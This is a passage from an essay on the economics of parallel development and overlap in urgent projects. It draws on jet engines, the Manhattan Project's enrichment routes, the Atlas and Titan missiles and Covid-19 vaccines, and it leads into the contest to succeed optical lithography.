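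Changes on this scale make it risky to choose a single design at the outset, but developing several in parallel helps only if tests separate the good designs from the bad before the developer has spent most of the money. Klein thought that tests of jet engines usually did this. A preliminary model that demonstrated the new components might cost $5 million to $15 million, and it greatly improved predictions of the engine's final performance. After spending a third to a half of the total budget, a developer could usually tell fairly clearly which engines would be good.

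On those figures, a developer who develops three engines to the one-third mark and then finishes only the best one spends about 1.7 times the cost of a single engine. Waiting until the halfway mark to choose raises this to twice the cost of a single engine. Klein did not measure how much time this would save.

The evidence from airborne radar was much less encouraging. Klein's group examined a dozen programmes, nearly all based on principles that engineers had understood since the Second World War. In ten of them, the developer spent several times as much after the first full test of the system as before it. Reliability was the main problem. Engineers ran the equipment until it broke, fixed the main causes, and repeated the process under harder conditions. Experts often couldn't agree on why something had failed. A developer who picked the best radar at the first full test would still have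 had most of the spending ahead.

Klein also measured how quickly forecasts improved, using 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programmes and 71 cost estimates from 22 aircraft and missile systems. In both groups the errors shrank at a roughly steady rate as development went on, although in one missile programme the forecasts got worse after work began. Early cost estimates were much less consistent when the programme aimed at a large technical advance. The early stages were relatively cheap, so Klein argued that developers learned more per dollar at the beginning than at the end.

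Scherer thought this average hid an important difference. In a comment published with Klein's paper, he argued that developers learn early whether a design is feasible and roughly how well it will perform, but learn late how reliable it will be and how much it will cost to operate. This would explain why Klein's engines and radars looked so different. For lithography, it suggests that parallel work is better at finding a light source with enough power than at finding one that will run for months without trouble.

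The two economists also disagreed about why plans went wrong. Scherer guessed that difficulties nobody could have foreseen or avoided caused less than 30% of the errors in time and cost forecasts. Others came from optimistic estimates meant to win approval, changes of priority, shortages of funds, slow decisions and contractors who kept their best people on other work. One fighter went through four engines partly because the first-choice engine was going to a more important aircraft. Its planners had known from the start that they might use any of the four. If Scherer was right, a well-funded developer with firm priorities could save a good deal of time without adding branches.

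Klein objected that the fighter with the largest initial funding and the greatest urgency was also the one engineers had to modify most before it entered service. He favoured rushing aircraft into testing but not into production. One fighter is very little evidence, but it suggests that a generous budget doesn't prevent technical problems.

Klein noticed that nearly all the outstanding programmes he had studied began with a loose definition of the system, tested hardware early and tried several approaches to difficult problems. He couldn't show that these habits caused the success. Scherer warned that extra approaches also had drawbacks that didn't appear in the budget. They spread the best engineers more thinly, and he had seen projects suffer because managers with too many options were slow to choose between them. Neither measured the size of these effects.

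### Duplicated research effort across an economy

Economists who study long-run growth ask a similar question on a larger scale, namely how much faster technology advances when more people work on it. Doubling the number of researchers may not double progress, because some will duplicate each other's work. Charles Jones included this effect in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) by raising the number of researchers to a power, usually written λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, but if λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers.

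The exponent λ implies a time-cost elasticity of (1 − λ) ÷ λ for a project that needs a fixed amount of research output and whose only cost is researchers' time. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers finish in half the time, so the project costs twice as much, an elasticity of 1. Graves's range of 1 to 2 corresponds to a λ between 0.5 and about 0.33.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum, in *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (1993), gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the related question of how patents rise with research spending. Those values imply time-cost elasticities from 9 down to about 0.7. Speed is fairly cheap if λ is 0.6, but if it is 0.1, a 30% cut in time would multiply the cost by about 25.

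Patents are also a poor measure of technical progress, since companies differ in how often they apply for them and most patents are worth little. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a company with an unusually promising idea may both spend more on research and file more patents, which makes extra spending look more productive than it is.

Data on long-run growth can't determine λ, because the models contain a second unknown. New ideas may get harder to find as technology advances, and Jones represented this with another exponent, φ. In his model, technology grows in the long run at λ ÷ (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. These rates fit a λ of 1 and a φ of −1, which means no duplication but ideas that get much harder to find. They fit a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0 equally well. Economists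 therefore often assume a value for λ instead of estimating it.

Even a precise estimate for the whole economy might not apply to a single developer. Rival companies duplicate research partly because they keep their results secret, but one developer running ten branches can share results between them. On the other hand, an economy has thousands of separate projects for additional researchers to join, while the developer of one machine soon runs out of useful work to give them. The formula also has no minimum time, so it implies that enough researchers could finish a lithography machine in any length of time, however short.

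## The Manhattan Project's parallel routes to bomb material

In 1959, Nelson argued for parallel development using the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The project needed a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1942 nobody could reliably predict which way of producing it would be quickest. The project's leaders had plenty of money but very little time.

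Uranium-235 and plutonium both looked suitable for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest is hard because the two kinds of atom behave alike and differ only slightly in weight. Plutonium, a newly discovered element, forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile.

### Five horses in a race

James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped oversee the research under Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science agency. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Conant counted five methods and called them horses in a race. Three separated uranium by electromagnetism, gaseous diffusion or centrifuge. The other two used piles, one with graphite and one with heavy water. Some of his colleagues counted four, treating the piles as one method.

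In February 1942 Conant proposed funding all five approaches until July, when he hoped one would be clearly ahead. Even if none was, and work on all five continued at full speed until the end of the year, he expected the research to cost at most $17 million. By May, Scherer writes, officials expected building the plants to cost about $100 million for each approach, so the research would cost less than 4% as much as building plants for all five.

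No method was clearly ahead by then. Conant told Bush that all five looked equally promising and were about to enter expensive pilot plants, but that unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. He warned that discarding some of them now might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). On 23 May the section leaders recommended taking every method to the pilot stage and planning full production for each. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, they did so because they could not pick a favourite, money was easy to get and the war might depend on the answer.

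In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. He soon asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anything between ten and a thousand guests. His rule was to build both methods when one was good and another was promising.

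### How the favourite kept changing

The official histories record at least seven rankings of the methods in about two years.

| Date | Who made the judgement | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | British MAUD committee | Gaseous diffusion; dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and plutonium |
| November 1941 | US review under Arthur Compton | The centrifuge, as further advanced than gaseous diffusion |
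| March 1942 | Bush | Electromagnetic separation, as a possible short cut |
| Autumn 1942 | Committee running the research | Considered putting all the money on electromagnetic separation |
| November 1942 | The same committee and its military counterpart | The pile and electromagnetic separation, ahead of gaseous diffusion; no centrifuge plant |
| December 1942 | Engineers under Warren Lewis | Gaseous diffusion first; only a small electromagnetic plant |
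| Summer 1943 | Groves | Doubled the electromagnetic plant and reduced gaseous diffusion to supplying it |

A government that backed only the leading separation method would have switched from gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge, then to electromagnetic separation, then back to gaseous diffusion, all within eighteen months.

The centrifuge's prospects declined more than those of any other method. In January 1942 planners wanted a pilot plant with 24 machines and thought 6,000 would be enough for a small production plant. By the autumn the estimate for the same plant had risen to as many as 25,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, because the experimental machine separated only 60% as much as theory predicted. The full-size model also vibrated badly, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. Conant told Bush in late October that the centrifuge was the weakest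 of the methods. On 12 November the committee overseeing Groves decided against a production plant, though limited research continued until January 1944. The Nuclear Museum describes the end of the centrifuge project as long and bitter because supporters repeatedly tried to revive it.

Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found from Army documents that by early 1944 engineers had run a full-scale prototype centrifuge at close to production speed, and that pilot units had come close to the separation predicted by theory. Decades later, poorer countries usually chose the centrifuge to enrich uranium. The committee seems to have dropped a method that worked, but it probably would not have been ready in time.

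In December 1942, Bush told the government's top policy group that he had hoped to be down to one or two methods by then. He still had three, and thought it unsafe to drop another (*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, National Security Archive, 1942).

Scherer counts four approaches that reached production. Of Conant's five, only gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the graphite pile did so on a large scale. The programme also built heavy-water plants in case the graphite piles performed poorly. In 1944 it added a fourth production method, thermal diffusion, which was not among Conant's five.

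### Building the plants before testing them

At the November 1942 meetings, the committees also decided to take all three surviving methods straight to full scale. A chemical company would normally build a pilot plant first, to find the faults in a new process before designing the full-size plant. For gaseous diffusion, Bush reported that a ten-stage trial plant was under construction but would not be ready until the middle of 1943. He intended to start on the planned 4,600-stage production plant without waiting for it.

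This was an extreme form of overlap, because the engineers were designing factories while the basic research was still going on. Gosling attributes the problems at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to skipping the pilot stage. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the plant's first production unit run by July. When operators started it that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the unit down in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The second unit did little better. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and the equipment for the next stage of the process needed a complete redesign.

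The gaseous diffusion plant was in a worse position because it depended on a membrane with millions of tiny holes that nobody could yet make to the required standard. Contractors put up a half-mile-long building for the plant anyway. Groves cut out the most difficult part of the plant in 1943 and later ordered a crash programme on the membrane. By mid-1944 the whole project was spending $100 million a month, and the diffusion plant still risked standing idle.

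Skipping a proper pilot stage for the electromagnetic plant may still have saved time, despite four months of breakdowns, because the pilot stage would probably have taken longer than the delay it prevented. Finishing even the small diffusion trial plant would have taken more than half a year, and engineers would then have had to run it, study the results and design the full-scale plant.

The plutonium route kept a partial pilot stage. DuPont, the chemical company in charge of it, built a smaller pile and a chemical plant at Oak Ridge while work on the main site at Hanford, in Washington state, went ahead. Although the pilot pile was cooled by air and Hanford's would be cooled by water, the pilot plant showed that one step of the planned chemical process didn't work, in time to replace it at Hanford. DuPont had to scale up the laboratory work behind that step about a billion times. The Oak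 Ridge site that held the pilot plant cost about $27 million, or 1.4% of the programme's total spending. This suggests that a pilot plant can be worth building even in a great hurry, if the main plant doesn't wait for it.

### Plants that fed one another

In the spring of 1944 neither of the big separation plants was producing what the bomb designers needed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the designers' laboratory at Los Alamos, drew Groves's attention to thermal diffusion, a method the programme had passed over. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing it since before the Manhattan Project began. Bush and Conant had looked at his work in 1942 and decided it would take too long. Because Roosevelt wanted the Navy kept out of the bomb programme, Groves did not know how far Abelson had got.

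Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so it was poorly suited to doing all the enrichment. Oppenheimer suggested using it for the first stage and feeding the product to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with more than twenty times as many columns as Abelson's. The new plant took its steam from the power station next to the gaseous diffusion plant and began producing in early 1945.

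At first both diffusion plants supplied the electromagnetic plant. In February 1945 a committee concluded that the uranium should go through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and the gaseous diffusion plant's performance in April confirmed this. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, worked out the complicated schedule for moving material between the plants.

Lenfle builds his analysis on this episode. In Nelson's model, the developer finishes one branch and scraps the rest. Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project's managers could also combine branches, move people and money between them, and add new ones later. He divides the project into a race between competing methods until mid-1944, a reorganisation that lasted until February 1945, and a final push.

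The change was probably more gradual than that. By Gosling's account, Groves had already decided in the late summer of 1943 that gaseous diffusion would supply partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. In the crisis of 1944, managers extended an idea they had already begun to use.

Being able to combine designs can be worth more than building an extra prototype. Suppose that in Nelson's fighter example two poor designs had a 50% chance of combining into a good one at no extra cost. Building two prototypes would then cost $79 million and take 45.4 months on average, compared with $90.8 million and 46.5 months for three prototypes that can't be combined.

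But these plants were unusually easy to combine. Each took in uranium and put out uranium that was a little richer, so engineers could connect them in any useful order without redesigning the processes, although some of the electromagnetic equipment needed changes to handle the new feed. Lenfle points out that the plutonium route had no such connection to the uranium plants, and the programme carried both through to the end. He expects combination to depend on how modular the designs are. By that standard, most of a lithography machine is a poor candidate. If two wafer stages are both too slow, the developer can't get the speed of a good one by passing a wafer from one to the other.

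Nelson's kind of selection did take place where designs were still cheap. The Chicago scientists had plans for piles cooled by helium, water and liquid metal. In October 1942 Groves told them to decide within a week, arguing that even a wrong decision was better than none. They ranked helium first, and DuPont agreed. In February 1943 DuPont switched to water, after new measurements had made water cooling look feasible. Engineers had spent some months on the rejected designs, but no one had built factories based on them.

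### A spare bomb design

Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. Most of its effort went into a fairly conventional one that the staff expected to work with either material, while a small group studied a much harder one, called implosion, as a back-up. In the spring of 1944 the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot pile differed from earlier laboratory samples, and by July tests showed that the conventional design would not work with it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In case the measurements were wrong, he closed the work on the conventional plutonium bomb so that he could restart it at any time in the following month with no more than a month's delay. The programme successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later.

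The back-up group had started work in 1943, so having it saved at most a year or so. A small group also cost little compared with a production plant. Most of the later progress, however, came from repeated rounds of testing. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) describes how the scientists started without a theory of implosion, so they ran crude tests to see what happened and used the results to revise both the theory and the next test.

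### What each route cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending on each site through the end of 1945. The table below compares that spending with the estimates in Bush's report.

| Route or activity | Estimate, December 1942 ($ million) | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 150 | 512 | 27% |
| Electromagnetic separation | 10 | 478 | 25% |
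| Thermal diffusion | – | 16 | 1% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | 100 | 390 | 21% |
| Heavy water | 20 | 27 | 1% |
| Los Alamos | – | 74 | 4% |
| Shared services, materials, research and other costs | – | 393 | 21% |
| Total | 400 | 1,890 | 100% |

The total comes to more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars, by the National Park Service's conversion. Part of the increase is due to accounting, because the final figures include operating costs while the estimates for individual plants cover only construction. Much of the rest came from building more than first planned. Bush's $10 million was for a small electromagnetic plant, which Groves then enlarged several times.

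The whole programme cost almost five times what Bush expected, but it came close to his schedule. He saw almost no chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance by the end of that year, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The first test was on 16 July 1945. Groves and his colleagues kept to the schedule by spending more money when things went wrong, as a developer who values time very highly should.

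The time the parallel routes saved is harder to estimate. The first test used plutonium. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later and a second plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days after that. In hindsight, the plutonium route alone would have produced a bomb at about the same time. The three uranium plants, which took 53% of the money, brought the first attack forward by three days.

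In the summer of 1944, the conventional plutonium design had been abandoned and implosion seemed unlikely to work, so uranium was the safer bet. A second material was worth pursuing because the first might fail. But DuPont and Los Alamos went from the first chain reaction, in December 1942, to a tested plutonium bomb in 31 months, largely by starting each step before the previous one had finished. This suggests that competition between the routes was not the main reason the programme was quick.

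### How much the case proves

Few developers have had so much reason to hurry. In December 1942, Bush thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead. The German programme was in fact hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but American spending reflected what Bush and his colleagues believed. Nobody seems to have estimated what a month's delay would cost, but the cost of the war gives an idea of the scale. Brookings estimates that the war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars. That is $75 billion a month over the 44 months from January 1942 to August 1945, compared with $21.6 billion for the entire bomb programme. On money alone, the programme was worth its cost if it could be expected to shorten the war by nine days. When delay is that expensive, Nelson's reasoning supports many more branches than most companies could justify.

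The physics was also fairly well known. The physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 report says that before the project began, scientists had published the main facts about fission and could see several paths to a chain reaction. Large gaps in knowledge remained and the engineering was full of surprises, but the leaders were mostly choosing between ways to scale up processes that worked in principle. EUV lithography is similar in this respect, so the comparison is reasonable. The Manhattan Project would be a weaker guide to a project that might turn out to be impossible.

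In another way, the Manhattan Project's product was much less demanding than a chipmaking tool, because the project needed only a few bombs. By Brookings' count, it had made four by the end of the war, including the one it tested and one it never used. The electromagnetic plant could therefore be wasteful and unreliable, with almost 22,000 people keeping it going by the spring of 1945. A lithography company has to deliver dozens of machines a year, and each must run for years in a customer's factory at a cost the customer will accept. Scherer argued that developers learn about reliability and running costs late in a project, which is a much bigger problem for a toolmaker than it was for Groves.

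It is also hard to draw lessons from the Manhattan Project because it is a famous success. Lenfle chose it because earlier writers on parallel development had made it their standard example, and they chose it knowing how it ended. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, notes that it is commonly regarded as one of the most successful large projects of the twentieth century. People still invoke it in arguments about spending. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* cites it in defence of overlapping American military projects today, and commentators have described China's lithography effort as a Manhattan Project. If implosion had failed and the separation plants had succeeded a year later, the same decisions might now be a standard example of waste. A fair test would need a list of urgent programmes that pursued many approaches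 in parallel and failed, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

Not all successful crash programmes used parallel routes. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile. Groves and his colleagues explored several solutions at once, while the Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process. The paper attributes the difference to what each team knew at the start, which suggests that urgency and a large budget alone do not justify a broad parallel strategy.

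## Ballistic missiles and Covid-19 vaccines

The US Air Force also combined parallel branches with overlap when it developed its first long-range missiles in the 1950s, as did Operation Warp Speed with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The evidence from these two American crash programmes is enough to estimate roughly how much time the branches saved.

The Air Force wanted an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 miles. The aircraft company Convair had been working on one, called Atlas, under an Air Force contract since 1951, but with little money and low priority. In May 1954, worried about Soviet progress, the Air Force made Atlas its most urgent project. Schriever took charge that August.

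### Two missiles with separate contractors

Atlas had an unusual fuel tank that kept its shape only when pressurized. In July 1954 a scientific advisory board, fearing that the tank might collapse under stress, recommended developing a second missile. The fear proved unfounded, according to the historian Jacob Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020). The second missile, Titan, had a rigid tank and two stages, so its upper engine had to start in mid-flight, whereas Atlas lit all its main engines on the ground. The Air Force approved Titan in April 1955 and gave the Martin Company the airframe contract by October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

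By then Schriever's office had hired second contractors for some of Atlas's subsystems. Johnson (2002) explains in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* that a second contractor raised the chance of technical success and put pressure on the first. Most of the second contractors moved to Titan, so parts that had begun as backups for Atlas could go into Titan instead. Atlas's own parts went into Thor, a shorter-range missile that the Air Force started in late 1955. The table lists the main contractors named in *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress.

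| Subsystem | Atlas | Titan | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Convair | Martin | Douglas |
| Engines | Rocketdyne | Aerojet-General | Rocketdyne |
| Radio guidance | General Electric, Burroughs | Bell Laboratories, Remington Rand | – |
| Inertial guidance | American Bosch Arma | AC Spark Plug | AC Spark Plug |
| Nose cone | General Electric | AVCO | General Electric |

The missile programs also shared engineering knowledge. One company, Ramo-Wooldridge, oversaw the technical work on all three. Its engineers halved Atlas's weight by rethinking the nose cone and added 600 miles to Titan's range by correcting Martin's planned flight path.

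### What the second missile was worth

Atlas first flew in June 1957. The Air Force declared it operational after a launch on 9 September 1959, five years and four months after making it the top priority. An operational Titan first flew successfully eleven months later, on 10 August 1960, according to the U.S. Space Force. An October 1957 plan scheduled the first Titan unit to be ready in November 1961. Titan therefore did not give the Air Force a missile sooner by being ready first.

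Titan was still useful as insurance. The Air Force signed Martin's contract for Titan in October 1955, 20 months before Atlas first flew. If Atlas's tank had collapsed on that flight, the early start would have saved those 20 months. If the chance of such a failure was one in five, starting early saved four months on average. On that assumption, and leaving aside Titan's value as a weapon, the early start was worth paying for only if each month saved was worth at least a quarter of Titan's cost.

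That cost is hard to isolate, because the missiles shared managers, test sites and Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers. By May 1960 the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to all its ballistic missiles and was spending about $2 billion a year. In 1956 the Air Force Secretary, Donald Quarles, called one of the two long-range missiles, Atlas and Titan, redundant and proposed dropping it, according to the National Park Service. Schriever replied that dropping Titan could delay Atlas, because their subsystem tests were so closely linked. He kept both but cut the next year's budget request from $1.67 billion to $1.34 billion, according to an official history (Neufeld, 1990). The cuts included removing 40 Atlas missiles, cancelling an engine programme for Titan, reducing Titan's nose cone tests and stretching its schedule.

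Trevor Gardner, the official who had championed the programme in Washington, also argued that competition between the missiles saved time. The claim is plausible, but both men were defending their budgets, and neither seems to have measured how much time it saved.

Other changes saved more time than Titan could have. In early 1954 planners did not expect Atlas to be ready until after 1965. The RAND Corporation then proposed changes that would bring the date forward by at least five years. One was to relax the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two or three miles, which became acceptable once physicists expected to build a small, powerful hydrogen bomb. Atlas also used engines that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, earlier programmes such as the Navaho cruise missile had developed almost to their final form. In 1955 Schriever and Gardner won permission to bypass most of the Air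 Force's reviewers, and by 1958 this had cut the average wait for a contract to build industrial facilities from 251 days to 43.

### Why Schriever thought speed was cheap

Schriever's view that the quickest approach was also the cheapest contradicts the usual tradeoff between time and cost. Scherer thought Schriever had in mind what Peck and Scherer called the overhead effect, in which a slow project costs more because its overheads last longer. This probably happened in many of the oil and gas projects.

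Suppose overheads cost $10 million a month and the work itself costs 16,000/T million dollars, where T is the number of months the project takes. The total, in millions of dollars, is then 10T + 16,000/T. Shortening the project from 60 months to 40 cuts the total from $867 million to $800 million, the minimum. Shortening it further to 20 months raises the total to $1 billion. In this example, Schriever's claim that going faster saves money holds only down to 40 months.

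Some evidence suggests that parts of the missile programme were too slow. In March 1959 Schriever's former division recommended switching Titan to fuels that could stay in the tank, which would allow a launch in 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Headquarters took until November to agree, apparently because the change would cost about $163 million. GAO found no sign that the delay had saved money. The delay had only postponed the spending, and the improved missile's planned date slipped by five months.

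Gardner described the strategy differently when he said, "We have to buy time with money". The cost of overlap suggests his description was often more accurate.

### Retrofits and failures

The missile programme could not have avoided some overlap. A few prototype aircraft can make hundreds of test flights between them, but a missile flies only once, so the Air Force needed a production line before it could test properly. But it went much further, designing the missiles, their factories, their bases and the crews' training all at the same time.

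Correcting a fault found in testing could require changes to factory tooling, finished missiles, ground equipment and training. Johnson describes large cost overruns that arose when contractors threw out tooling and the Air Force rebuilt bases. It was also unclear what contractors had agreed to do, because engineers often settled design changes in meetings without recording them in the contracts.

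Thor shows the effects most clearly, because the Army was developing a similar missile, Jupiter, more cautiously. The Air Force had planned to begin flying Thor two months after the first captive test, in which engineers hold an assembled missile down and fire its engines. It then rescheduled the flights to start seven months earlier, and the test stands were ten months late, so Thor first flew 16 months before its first captive test. The Army gave every assembled Jupiter a captive test before flight and had better results. Thors also arrived at the launch site needing so many changes that they waited more than four months on average to fly, compared with less than a month for Jupiters.

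Both services then had trouble with the same turbopump, which feeds fuel to the engine. The Army stopped flying in February 1958, fixed the pump, resumed in May and had no more failures of that kind. The Air Force kept flying. GAO concluded that the Air Force could have prevented the loss of one Atlas and one Thor, without delaying the programme, by sending the engines back for a modification it had already approved for new ones.

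Even so, Thor reached its users first. The Air Force began deploying it in Britain in September 1958, while Jupiter had still not gone overseas in December 1960. This doesn't prove that overlap was faster, because the Air Force was responsible for deploying both missiles and had tried to get Jupiter cancelled. The Air Force also refused GAO's auditors many of its records, so their evidence was limited.

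Atlas was operational in September 1959 only in a loose sense. Six months before the date it was due to be operational, the fifth Atlas in a row had exploded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force told Congress in 1960 that its missiles were nearly 80% reliable, but one of Schriever's deputies put the figure at 56%. That October, the command that operated Atlas complained that it had spent a year with no chance of launching one and hitting a target. An Atlas explosion had destroyed its launch facilities in March, and a Titan test explosion did the same in December.

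Overlap explains only some of the failures. Of thirteen failures in the Atlas D series, the first series in the operational configuration, two came from design flaws and two from engine problems. Random part failures caused five and human error caused four. Better inspection and training might have prevented many of those nine without changing the schedule.

The Air Force eventually responded by controlling changes more strictly. Engineers had sometimes found that the missile on the launch pad didn't match its drawings, because someone had modified it without telling them. From 1959, the managers of Minuteman, a newer missile, had a board approve every change, and they soon required an estimate of the cost and delay each would cause. Minuteman finished on time and within budget. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Minuteman also burned solid fuel, which eliminated the pumps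 and leaks that had troubled Atlas.

### Six vaccines on three platforms

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). One relief law passed that March provided more than $2 trillion, so a vaccine that shortened the crisis even slightly would probably have been worth the money.

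The government backed six vaccine candidates based on three platforms, which are methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to different diseases. It had considered a fourth platform but chose no candidate from it. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells.

| Platform | How it presents the spike protein | Candidates | US authorisation by August 2021 |
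|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Gives cells instructions to make it | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both, in December 2020 |
| Live vector | Uses a harmless virus to carry the instructions | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Janssen only |
| Protein | Injects the protein itself | Sanofi/GSK, Novavax | Neither |

According to GAO, no licensed vaccine had used the mRNA or live-vector platform before, while the protein platform had a long record. A government that backed only the protein platform would still have had no authorised vaccine in August 2021, when GAO stopped updating its tracker. Backing a wider range of platforms saved at least eight months.

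The odds before the trials also favoured developing several vaccines at once. Two of the six candidates won authorisation by the end of 2020. If each had started with an independent one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance of having at least one vaccine by then would have been 91%, compared with 33% for a single candidate. The real chance with six was probably lower, because they all targeted the same protein and could have failed together.

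It is less clear that the government had to pay for the branches. BioNTech started work in mid-January 2020, four months before Warp Speed began. According to Wikipedia's article on *Operation Warp Speed*, Pfizer's chief executive said the company took no Warp Speed money for development. Their vaccine won authorisation on 11 December, ahead of Moderna's. The first vaccine might therefore have arrived on the same day if the government had funded no development, though nobody could have relied on that in May.

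The government still gained from a second success because, unlike a second missile design, a second working vaccine added to the supply of doses by bringing another set of factories into production. But the candidates also competed for supplies. Staff at one factory told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had normally been ready to ship within a week.

### Where the vaccine programme saved time

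Most of the early speed came from research done before the pandemic. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first American trial began in March. Studies of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already pointed to the spike protein as a target. None of the three platforms required researchers to grow the new virus, and some companies could use data from other vaccines on the same platform. Janssen, for example, had used its platform for an Ebola vaccine. This work had taken many years, and no amount of money in 2020 could have replaced it in a few weeks.

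Overlap saved time in two ways. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials, which brought authorisation closer. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they had the results. This didn't affect the date of authorisation, but it meant that doses were ready when it came. The first Americans outside the trials received the vaccine on 14 December, three days after Pfizer's authorisation. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, far short of 300 million. If they had waited for authorisation before starting production, the same doses would probably have arrived several months later.

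### Why trials set a time floor

About eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first vaccine authorisation, and trials and their review took roughly nine of them. More candidates could not have shortened those nine months much, because each one had to go through the same steps.

Every company first tested its vaccine on a small group to check its safety and the immune response before beginning a phase 3 trial, which compares thousands of vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's were 28. The analyses behind the authorisations also included about two months of monitoring for side effects. Even if a company had enrolled every volunteer on the first day and regulators had reviewed the results overnight, phase 3 would have taken nearly three months.

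Spending more to enroll more volunteers can shorten part of a vaccine trial. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections among its unvaccinated volunteers, and 1% of them catch the virus each month. That would take three months with 5,000 unvaccinated volunteers and one month with 15,000. But enrolling more people doesn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes six weeks to appear.

### Finished products and changing machines

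A vaccine stays the same throughout its phase 3 trial, because the results apply only to the version that the volunteers received. Six companies can therefore test six finished products side by side, and after one round the government knows which ones work. It is also fairly safe for a company to make doses during the trial, because it can use them without modification if the trial succeeds and throw them away if it fails.

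A missile's design changes after nearly every test. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers planned for this by testing parts on the ground and then flying only the airframe, engines and autopilot. They added other subsystems in later flights, once the simpler version worked. They wanted the complete missile to succeed in 90% of test flights, which meant that each subsystem could fail only 2% or 3% of the time. For example, if a missile has four subsystems that each work 97.5% of the time, the whole missile works about 90% of the time (0.975⁴).

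Some faults appeared only in these later rounds. Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that engineers could test for vibrations caused by sloshing fuel only in flight, and that many problems arose when they joined subsystems. Engineers could not learn how Atlas's parts would behave together by flying Titan. They could easily apply lessons from one missile to another only where the missiles shared a part, such as the turbopump used in Atlas, Thor and Jupiter.

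The Air Force could test more often by building more missiles. It flew 15 Atlas D missiles between April and December 1959, about one every two and a half weeks. But engineers still had to find the cause of each failure, design a correction and install it. If that took four months, six more missiles would fly before the first corrected one was ready. The developer of a lithography machine faces the same delay between finding a fault and testing the repair, and has far fewer machines to test.

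## The contest to succeed optical lithography, 1990s to 2000s

Unlike the missile and vaccine programmes, which the US government organised, the search for a successor to optical lithography had nobody in charge. From the late 1980s, rival chipmakers, toolmakers, consortia and governments funded at least five new ways of printing chips because they expected the existing method, which focuses ultraviolet light through lenses, to stop improving soon. EUV lithography succeeded, but about 15 years later than its backers had planned. For most of those years, chipmakers relied on immersion lithography, which had not been on the shortlist of successors.

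The chip industry had long expected the end of optical lithography. Griff Resor, who developed the first commercially successful wafer stepper, dates the search for a replacement to 1978, when a US programme chose direct writing with an electron beam (*Charting different roadmaps for lithography at Japanese litho firms*, 2001). He thought the industry would have abandoned optics far too soon if it had kept to that plan. In 1997 Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that optics would "hit a wall at 130 nm in about ten years", according to Semiconductor Digest.

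### Five candidates

In proximity X-ray lithography, the mask sits 10 to 20 micrometres above the wafer, and X-rays cast its shadow on the photoresist. There is no lens to shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask has to be as small as the pattern on the chip, whereas the pattern on an optical mask is usually four times larger. Any error in an X-ray mask therefore reaches the wafer at full size instead of being reduced to a quarter. Burn Lin, who worked on lithography at TSMC, calculated in *Marching of the microlithography horses* that this raises the typical variation in line width from 9% to 17%.

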